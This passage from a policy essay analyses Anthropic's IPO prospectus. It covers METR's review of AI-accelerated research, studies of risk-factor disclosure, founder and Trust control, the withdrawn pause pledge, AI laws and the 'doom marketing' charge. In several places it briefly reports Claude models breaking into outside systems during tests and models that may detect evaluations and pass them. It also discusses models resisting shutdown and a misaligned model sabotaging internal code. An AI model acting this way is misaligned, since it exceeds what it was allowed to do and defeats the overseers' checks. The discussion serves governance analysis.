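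Anthropic's public wording was therefore defensible, but its emphasis was misleading, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

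On the same day, 5 November, METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The team estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up in October, but called this estimate subjective.

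Anthropic revised the prospectus as this work was ending. On 26 October it wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and that it might be about to meet the threshold. Zinner found that on 10 November it told investors it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and by "what we expect from future models". It also deleted a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

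Every buyer in the offering could have read this disclosure. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where people interested in AI safety would normally look. Investors who read the amendment therefore learned something that Anthropic had not announced there. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic consistently tells investors less than it tells everyone else.

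Still, the disclosure omits which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when. Anthropic also based the decision on expectations rather than on what it had observed from current models. Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress it achieved without much help from AI, and Brinsa points out that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger.

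Outsiders cannot settle the question because, METR reported, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a company worried about a race has some grounds for withholding information that would speed up its competitors. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and they leave investors relying on a conclusion whose basis they cannot examine.

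### Whether risk factors tell investors anything

Accounting researchers have studied this since 2005, when the SEC began requiring risk factors in annual reports. In a 2014 paper, John Campbell and four co-authors counted words related to five types of risk, such as legal and financial risk, and compared the counts with other measures of each company's risk. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it and gave more space to the types of risk they were most exposed to. Investors seemed to use the information, since unexpectedly long disclosures were associated with more volatile shares and lower company values.

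On that evidence, the length of Anthropic's section is itself informative, but later studies are less encouraging. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found in 2017 that the typical annual report had roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013 while becoming more repetitive and less specific. Three topics, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all of the growth. In 2019, Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang found that markets reacted less to unexpected warnings about companies' access to money after the 2008 financial crisis than before it.

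Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu tested in 2016 whether specific warnings are more useful than vague ones. They used software to count the names of people, places and organisations, dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and divided the count by the total number of words. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with higher scores, and financial analysts were better at judging the risks of the companies that wrote them.

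Anthropic's 61-word sentence about existential risk contains no such item, so it scores zero. Its warning about the dispute with the Pentagon almost has to include several, because the story involves President Trump, the Department of War, two courts, and events in February, August and September. A 61-word passage with six of those names and dates would score almost 10%. By this measure, Anthropic tells investors far more about the lawsuit than about existential risk.

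Counting names, dates and figures is a crude measure, however. The words in which Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold contain none of these, yet they may be the most important addition to the filing. Comparing versions of a text can reveal changes that such a count misses. *Lazy Prices*, a 2020 paper by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, examined American companies' regular reports from 1995 to 2014. Companies that changed their wording substantially did worse afterwards than companies that repeated themselves. Betting against the companies that changed their wording and buying those that didn't earned up to 1.88% a month after adjustment for risk. Most investors apparently had not noticed the changes.

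All these studies cover companies whose shares were already trading, so their findings may not apply to a first prospectus. They do suggest that an investor with an hour should compare Anthropic's October and November texts before reading all 93 pages.

### Replies on Anthropic's behalf

Anthropic could reply that no defensible probability of extinction exists. It has never happened, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate, and a precise number in a prospectus would look more scientific than it is. This is a good reason not to print "12%" as a company forecast, but a weaker one for omitting Amodei's published range, because Anthropic could truthfully report that its chief executive holds that opinion without endorsing it. METR's assessment also shows that a range can be useful when the evidence is poor, provided its publishers explain how unsure they are.

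The estimates are also personal. Anthropic's several thousand employees don't all share one belief about the end of the world, and Hubinger was not speaking for the company. That answers the objection in Hubinger's case, but it is a weaker answer for Amodei, who runs the company and signs its registration statement.

Analysts who spoke to The Straits Times saw the risk section as a sign of openness. Serena Lim of Phillip Securities Research said that such disclosures strengthen accountability and help investors assess risks that are inherently hard to quantify. James Ooi of Tiger Brokers considered them more helpful than harmful in the long term, since they show that managers are aware of the dangers. Kenneth Goh of UOB Kay Hian could not recall another major US prospectus that warned of existential risk, but pointed out that Uber's 2019 prospectus disclosed that one of the company's self-driving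 cars had killed a pedestrian.

Anthropic is unusually open compared with other companies selling shares, which is the standard these analysts were using. Mowshowitz found the filing reticent because he was comparing it with what Anthropic's own people believe. The Uber example also shows what a specific disclosure looks like. Uber could report a death that had occurred, and Anthropic is likewise most informative when it reports its models' past break-ins.

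### Does understatement refute the charge of marketing?

If Mowshowitz is right, the risk factors make a poor advertisement. A company trying to impress buyers with its frightening power would have printed Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, and one trying to look conscientious would have said more about the profits it gives up for safety. Mowshowitz's reading therefore counts against the narrow version of the doom-marketing charge, that Anthropic inflated the warnings in the prospectus to sell shares.

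A broader version of the criticism could still be right. Anthropic's executives and researchers may be talking about extinction in public, where it attracts attention, while its lawyers keep to "could" in the prospectus, which buyers can sue over. Investors would then get a milder account than the public. But Anthropic did the reverse with the acceleration of research, playing it down in the public report in August and then disclosing in the November prospectus that it had met the threshold. Its progress between the two dates may explain part of the difference, and so may METR's criticism, which appeared five days before the second amendment.

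Fear of lawsuits would explain both patterns without any marketing plan. Lawyers have good reason to leave out a personal estimate of extinction risk that nobody can verify, and to insist on disclosing an internal decision that a plaintiff could later prove the company had made. If that is what happened, the vagueness about extinction reflects legal caution and isn't evidence that Anthropic's leaders privately think the danger is small.

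## Whether the warnings bind the company to anything

A prospectus can describe a danger accurately without giving investors any assurance that the company will act on it. Marcus Schuler made this complaint in an opinion piece for the AI news site Implicator on 26 October, the day the S-1 became public. His argument comes down to four statements:

1. Anthropic warns in the filing that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
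2. The filing contains no safety commitment that anyone can enforce.
3. The founders' pledges in it are "voluntary, revocable".
4. The warnings are therefore worthless.

Anthropic does warn of catastrophe, though often by reporting other people's concerns. But Schuler's conclusion that the warnings are "worthless" needs an unlisted assumption, that a warning has value only if it obliges whoever gives it to act. Few people would accept that as a general rule. When a surgeon tells a patient that one person in fifty dies during an operation, the patient can use that information to decide whether to go ahead, even though the surgeon has promised nothing. The conclusion is easier to defend if "worthless" means that the warnings don't assure anyone of how Anthropic will behave.

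Schuler treats the warnings as a "disclaimer", a term he takes from a 1975 paper by the sociologists John Hewitt and Randall Stokes. They used it for remarks, such as "I'm no expert, but", that people make to "ward off and defeat in advance" the bad impression their next words or actions might give. Anthropic's warnings most resemble a type they called sin licensing, in which a speaker admits that the next act may look like a violation and asks listeners not to treat it as an ordinary violation.

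The comparison partly fits, because Anthropic describes the dangers of advanced AI and then keeps building it. But Hewitt and Stokes did not claim that disclaimers are empty or insincere. A speaker can mean every word of one, and listeners may accept or reject it. They were also writing about remarks people choose to make in conversation, whereas the law required Anthropic to disclose its material risks. The warnings may affect readers in the way their concept describes and still be true and useful.

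Schuler also compares the filing with Google's from 2004. In a letter to investors, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote that Google was "not a conventional company" and promised not to be evil. The risks Google listed were conventional, starting with competition from Microsoft and Yahoo. Anthropic gives an extraordinary warning but promises little that anyone could hold it to.

Google's later history partly supports Schuler. In 2018 the company moved "don't be evil" to the last line of its code of conduct, and in 2025 it dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The founders' voting control, which Google had written into its charter, has lasted. But Google also set up and funded the philanthropic arm that the letter promised, so a company may keep a promise that nobody can enforce.

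### What the founders' pledges show

The pledges are Schuler's weakest evidence because they concern money, not safety. Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give 80% of their personal stake in Anthropic to philanthropic causes. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei outlined the pledge in a January essay, where he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Anthropic's filing leaves the timing and recipients open, and the founders could give through charities, private foundations or other vehicles.

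Charities cannot count on the money because the founders can revoke the pledges. Revoking them would also give people reason to trust the founders' other promises less. But whether or not founders give away the promised shares, they could still approve the release of a dangerous model or vote to delay it. Anthropic also had little choice but to call the pledges "revocable", since investors might otherwise have thought they were binding.

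The pledges affect safety indirectly by changing how much caution would cost the founders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* that each founder held 237 million to 241 million shares after the offering. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives their combined stake as 12.6% of the company, worth $138.9 billion at the offering price. The table shows what they would have left if they gave shares away, and what they would lose if delaying a model cut the share price by 10%.

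| Founders' combined position | Share of the company | Value at $83 a share | Votes held by the Founder LLC | Loss from a 10% fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the offering | 12.6% | $138.9 billion | 50.1% | $13.9 billion |
| After giving away 80% | 2.5% | $27.8 billion | 50.1% | $2.8 billion |
| After giving away 98% | 0.25% | $2.8 billion | 50.1% | $0.3 billion |

The votes stay the same because they come from a single Class F share, which belongs to the founders' company, the Founder LLC. A founder can remain a member of the LLC while keeping only 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the offering, so the table stops at 98%. The founders can also vote any ordinary shares they keep, which puts their total voting power somewhat above 50.1%.

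Donating the shares would therefore greatly reduce what the founders themselves would lose from a delay, although they might still care about the $11.1 billion that the recipients of the 80% would lose. If they revoked the pledges, they would have more to gain from releasing models quickly. Corporate law scholars worry more generally that people who control a company while owning little of it bear little of the loss from their mistakes. A small stake could therefore leave a founder freer to be reckless as well as careful.

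Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that each founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, worth some $280 million. The seven founders' sales add up to almost exactly the total that existing shareholders sold, so the founders appear to have been the only sellers apart from the company. Each sold about 1.4% of their stake, which is too little to change their incentives.

### Should a risk factor contain a promise?

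The main objection to Schuler is that risk factors were never meant to contain commitments. Item 105 does not require a company to say what it will do about a danger, and SEC staff often ask companies to remove reassuring language from their risk factors because it weakens the warnings. They might have asked Anthropic to remove a promise of safe conduct from its existential warning. By this reasoning, the lack of a commitment in the risk factors does not discredit them.

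Schuler could answer that he was judging the whole filing, and that Item 105 governs only one section of it. Anthropic could have put a safety commitment in its charter or in a contract and described it elsewhere in the prospectus. It made many other binding commitments, including purchase commitments and leases that Rijo found came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, also reported that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so Anthropic and its partners evidently know how to attach consequences to a measurable target.

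Google can insist on revenue targets because it is providing the money and both sides can measure revenue. The people an AI catastrophe would harm are not parties to any of these contracts, and the danger is much harder to measure than revenue. Anthropic may therefore have made no comparable safety commitment both because no one is in a position to demand one and because it is reluctant to give one.

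The commercial contracts also make a voluntary pause more expensive, because Anthropic would still owe money for much of the computing power if it stopped developing models for six months. To judge whether it would stop anyway, a reader has to look beyond the risk factors to who controls the company and which rules they must follow.

### Who can enforce the public benefit purpose

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance profit against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, a director who gave up large profits to protect strangers might have to explain how this would eventually benefit shareholders. Anthropic's directors can defend the same decision as part of their duty.

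Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A wealthy investor or a small fund could meet that condition, but someone injured by a Claude model could not sue on this ground without owning stock.

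The shareholders would then have to show that the directors breached their duty. A director satisfies that duty by making an informed and disinterested decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Anthropic's board could read the safety reports and still release a risky model, reasoning that a less careful competitor would otherwise dominate the market. A judge might disagree with that reasoning and still have to let the decision stand. The law therefore allows directors to be cautious but seldom requires it.

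### The founders and the Trust

Outside shareholders have little power to push the company in either direction. Anthropic tells buyers of its Class A shares, the only kind on sale to the public, that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% by issuing more shares. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A shareholders. The Class F share expires once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

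Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report on the September draft, quotes Anthropic's reason for this arrangement, which is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The arrangement protects the founders from investors who would oppose an expensive delay, which partly answers the worry that the stock market will push Anthropic to cut corners. But it leaves any delay to the founders' judgment and does not commit them to one.

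The Long-Term Benefit Trust could overrule them. Its trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, elect and can remove a majority of the directors through another special share, Class T. The founders' votes normally decide the remaining seats. Trust-appointed directors first became a majority of the board in April 2026.

Anthropic expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to train, they could not order anyone to stop. They would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them with people who would instruct or dismiss the chief executive, and training might be over before they had finished.

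Mowshowitz doubts that the trustees would try. He describes the Trust as a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields in which it says trustees have expertise. Lichtenberg lists four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was vacant. None of the four made a career in AI safety research. But trustees can hire technical advisers, and independence may matter more than expertise when the chief executive disagrees with them.

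### Why mission guardians fail

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, found only three companies that had tried giving such guardians power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will both hurt investors and damage the mission they were supposed to protect. Gioino (2026) described their paper in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* and interviewed Fried in June.

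When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawals by state pension funds followed. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, against the independent directors' wishes, and later spun off its ice-cream business.

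In November 2023, directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned, and the safety-minded directors lost their seats. Fried thought the directors had probably made OpenAI less safe, but did not accuse them of bad motives.

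Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's structure better because a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Fried expected that trustees, knowing this, would push the company in their preferred direction without going too far, but he acknowledged that the arrangement was untested. Three companies are a very small sample, and an ice-cream brand's political disputes have little in common with a decision about a dangerous AI model. The OpenAI case is closer, and it shows that formal power can depend heavily on whether staff accept its use.

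The offering has since changed who can stop the trustees. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, put the earlier threshold for overriding the Trust at 85% of the voting stock plus three-quarters of the board. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the Trust together with the employees, who receive a special class of shares with votes on certain protections. The restraint on the trustees that Fried describes therefore now depends largely on people inside the company.

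This could help safety, because outside investors who want faster growth can no longer threaten the Trust on their own. But it also makes the Trust a weak check on the founders. If the trustees tried to stop a model the founders wanted to build, the outcome might depend on employees who own shares and have spent months working on it. Some of Anthropic's staff take the danger very seriously, so they might support the trustees, although OpenAI's staff supported their chief executive against the board.

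### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic once made a commitment closer to the one Schuler wants. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the necessary safeguards in place. It also reserved the right to change its commitments if other developers did not match them.

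*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces how Anthropic weakened the promise. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI companies' risk management, responded by cutting Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and cut it again to 1.7 a year later. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version provides for regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding.

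Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the most advanced models will come from companies with weaker safeguards. According to *TIME*, Anthropic did promise to delay development if it was ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was significant, but its leaders would judge both conditions themselves.

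GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, largely accepted the company's reasoning. It noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and thought an honest description of what the company would do was better than a promise it was unlikely to keep. But it warned that other developers had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might copy the change. That is a serious risk, because an industry-wide pause is harder to arrange if each company will hold back only if the others do.

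Anthropic took the same position with investors, giving them fair warning that it does not intend to stop alone. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic would let evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors did, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also found that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

The policy still has some effect. Later revisions let the Trust demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, which would trigger extra safety rules, as Rijo explained. Eight days later, Zinner found, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold. But Anthropic wrote these procedures and can rewrite them, as it did in February.

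### Laws that already apply

Schuler is largely right that the filing contains no enforceable safety commitment, but some laws bind Anthropic anyway. The most relevant American law is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

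The company must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models. Ignoring its own published framework would break the law too. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 has two large gaps: it does not say how safe a model must be, and it lets a company change its framework as long as the company publishes the new version within 30 days and explains why. The law was already in force when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so breaching the policy would not necessarily break the law.

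The penalty is also small. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. If following the framework delayed a model by a month, and the delay cut that month's revenue by 5%, Anthropic would lose about $283 million in revenue, or 283 times the maximum fine. The attorney general might find several violations, and the bad publicity could cost more than the fines, but the fine alone would not deter a company that cared only about profit.

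New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. Developers must publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53, which contains no such ban.

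The EU's AI Act goes further because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, not just describe how they would do so. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and 3% of that is about $1 billion.

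Anthropic has also signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to keep developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Of Anthropic's remaining commitments, this is perhaps the closest to a promise to stop. Anthropic sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must show them to a regulator that can challenge them.

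Governments can also stop a company that has made no prior commitment. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours. The order came after the models' release and rested on evidence that the government kept classified. Such interventions are too unpredictable for a company to plan around or for the public to rely on when one is needed.

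### What a binding commitment could look like

Schuler asks for a covenant or a board trigger, a term that requires a specific response to specific evidence. Anthropic could put one in its charter. For example, if outside evaluators found that a model gave substantial help to a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon, the charter could bar the company from releasing it until most of the Trust's directors had certified that the safeguards worked. A shareholder could ask a Delaware court to block a release that broke this rule. The charter would also have to require the Trust's consent to any change, so that the founders and the board could not delete the rule on their own.

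A covenant in a financing contract could require Anthropic to keep specified safeguards in place and submit to outside tests, and could let the lender demand early repayment if the company did not comply. Lenders have lawyers and a strong reason to watch their borrowers, so they might enforce the term more reliably than scattered shareholders would. But they could also waive it, and a lender that depended on Anthropic's growth for repayment would have little interest in forcing the company to delay its best new product.

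Either kind of term could fail because of poor measurements. Anthropic admits that its models may detect when someone is testing them, so a dangerous model could pass. A precise threshold also invites disputes over results close to it. Anthropic's August estimate of how much AI had sped up its research fell just short of the policy's threshold. If crossing it had meant an automatic halt, the people making the estimate would have had billions of dollars at stake over a very small difference. An independent evaluator could reduce this problem, but only if it had access to the evidence and Anthropic could not dismiss it for an unwelcome answer.

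A rule about releases could also apply too late, because a misaligned model could damage Anthropic's own code and research without reaching a customer. A stronger rule would also cover training and internal use. It would cost more, and Kaplan's objection to it would be stronger, because Anthropic would halt its own research while competitors continued theirs.

These difficulties are reasons to write a commitment carefully, and a more modest commitment would avoid some of them. Anthropic could bind itself to let an independent evaluator publish its conclusions before each major release, without promising to halt the release. Unlike the warnings, this would assure investors that the company could not withhold an unfavourable assessment.

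### Schuler's test for the first public year

Schuler also says he would change his mind, even without a new covenant, if Anthropic delayed or limited a model at a visible cost during its first year as a public company, which runs until November 2027. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* had proposed a similar test in June, which Anthropic would meet by delaying or stopping something material and telling its shareholders why.

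Delaying a model for safety reasons would resemble what economists call a costly signal, an act that is believable because an insincere company would lose too much by copying it. Such a delay would be good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about safety, but it would not show that the warnings bind them, because they could still rush the next model. Anthropic could also blame safety for a delay caused by technical trouble. The absence of a delay would be harder to interpret, since a year might pass without any model dangerous enough to need one.

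Some of Anthropic's past decisions count in its favour. For example, it delayed a training run to improve security and restricted the release of an earlier model, Mythos. It also lost a $200 million Pentagon contract after refusing to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, though that dispute was about how a customer could use Claude, not whether a model was safe to build. Anthropic made all of these decisions before it had public shareholders to answer to.

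The most relevant event since the listing is the joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI issued on 5 December. Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

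吕 (2026), in *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* ("OpenAI and Anthropic issue a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography"), reports that both companies restricted access to the findings and strengthened the safeguards on their advanced models. They are also withholding their methods and the date of the discoveries. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

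This showed some restraint, since Anthropic gave up the chance to publish a striking result. But it limited only access to information, and nothing in the statement suggests that it delayed a model or lost revenue. Anthropic also acted with its main competitor and consulted closely with the government, so the episode does not show what it would do alone. Anthropic would come closer to passing Schuler's test if it later held back one of the unreleased models because of what the model could do to encryption, and reported the lost sales to its shareholders.

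## The charge of doom marketing and Cal Newport's argument

Holding back a profitable model would cost Anthropic money, but many of its critics think it earns money by talking about danger. They call this doom marketing, which means advertising a product by warning how dangerous it is. In June, Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) described the accusation as long-standing and paraphrased it as "hyping its own products as so good that they're bad".

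People who make the charge may have any of three claims in mind:

1. The warning raises demand for the product or the value of the company.
2. The company issues the warning for that reason.
3. The warning is false or exaggerated.

### Effect, motive and truth

Each claim can be true while the other two are false. In experiments published in 1996, the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that labels warning of violence made people more eager to watch a film. So a broadcaster that labels a violent film because the law requires it may gain viewers without exaggerating or trying to attract them.

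An accurate warning can also be marketing, even if it fails to attract buyers. A chilli-sauce maker might print a skull on its bottles, above a truthful note about the heat, to appeal to adventurous eaters, only to find that most shoppers choose something milder.

Businesses can also exaggerate a risk without trying to promote anything. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that can cause cancer or birth defects. Many post the notice without measuring exposure, because a sign costs far less than a lawsuit. A notice at the entrance to a car park may therefore greatly overstate the danger of parking there, though the owner posted it only for legal protection.

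Anthropic's critics disagree about which of these claims apply to it. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argued only that the warnings have the effect of helping to sell AI, "intentional or not". He reasoned that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. The warnings could have this effect even if the danger is real.

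Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), agreed that the warnings attract investment but thought them false. He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers whose warnings made news in September, were speaking in good faith, but argued that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers say that a model "wants" to avoid being switched off because describing it this way helps them predict its behaviour. In his view, they then slip into treating this figurative "want" as a real cause inside the machine that could generate further goals, such as seizing resources.

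Seymour has a point about the language, but a system can be dangerous without wanting anything, just as a faulty thermostat can overheat a house. The Claude models that broke into outside systems during Anthropic's tests did so whether or not they had goals in his sense. For safety, whether a system has such goals matters less than whether it keeps acting as if it had a harmful one, including in situations that nobody tested.

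Reacting to the first reports on the draft prospectus, the blogger Manton Reece (2026) wrote that he increasingly believed the risk to humanity was 0%. He did not accuse Anthropic of marketing, and in the same post he welcomed OpenAI's decision to scrap a model, GPT-6.1, over safety.

Because the claims are separate, rebutting one may not rebut the others. Coxon wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". If he is right, the charge about motive is wrong, at least for the people he had in mind. But a sincere warning can still raise a company's value.

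A warning could also help Anthropic by making the company look trustworthy, rather than by making its product look powerful. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter from November, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Its signatories include Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of building AI faster. They could both sign because objecting to the branding doesn't require a view on how likely extinction is.

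### From GPT-2 to "doom trolling"

The accusation is older than Anthropic. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Dario Amodei was then a research leader, announced a text generator called GPT-2 and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller versions.

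In March 2023, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful AI systems. Serazio notes that people voiced these fears before investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars more into AI. This history supports both sides. It is harder to accuse people of raising the alarm for profit if they did so before there was so much money to be made, but their warnings evidently did not deter investors.

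Anthropic has also used the subject in ordinary advertising. Frank Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, described a July commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI. The title is his interpretation, but Anthropic plainly chose to associate its brand with unease. That seems unusual. Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs.

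The newer phrase "doom trolling" comes from Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes about technology and work. He uses it to describe the publicity of AI companies that announce grave harms from their products while continuing to build them. He explained this in *Dear AI Companies*, a post on his website. It accompanied an essay that the *New York Times* had published online on 17 June, "Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Has to Stop". "Doom marketing" was already in use by then, and Newport neither coined that phrase nor used it as his own.

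His essay also appeared more than four months before Anthropic published the S-1, and he does not seem to have applied his term to the filing since. The filing's best-known critics did not use either phrase. The day after trading began, Virginia Heffernan (2026) wrote in *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* that Amodei was "talking his book", Wall Street slang for praising assets one owns. She took the expression from Amodei, who warned in 2024 that doing too much of it was "bad for your soul".

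John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, came closer to the claim about valuation in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (2026). He argued from the September draft that the offering made sense only to someone who believed Anthropic was about to win a race to a "godlike super intelligence". If he is right, the share price and the existential warning depend on much the same belief.

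But investors don't need quite so much faith to accept the price. The offering valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or 16 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. That is expensive, but revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and a few more years of fast growth could justify it. An investor who expected that growth might see the existential warning as irrelevant or even as a reason to pay less.

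### Accusations that resemble it

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was mainly complaining about academics and journalists who believe a company's boasts and turn them into dire warnings. For example, a professor who warns that an app controls its users' minds has accepted the app maker's claim that the app is extremely persuasive. The professor may be sincere and have nothing to sell, whereas doom marketing is a charge against the seller. Seymour applied Vinsel's word to people inside the AI companies, and in their case the two ideas overlap.

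In an interview for PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), Newport explained the charge of regulatory capture, which is that a company calls its technology dangerous in the hope of getting regulations that large companies can follow but that hold back their competitors. The company would gain from weaker competition, so the plan could work even if the warnings put off some customers.

Some laws Anthropic has supported do not fit this description. In 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which exempts start-ups from most of its requirements. *The MisAnthropic Statement* nevertheless accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and lists this separately from the company's branding.

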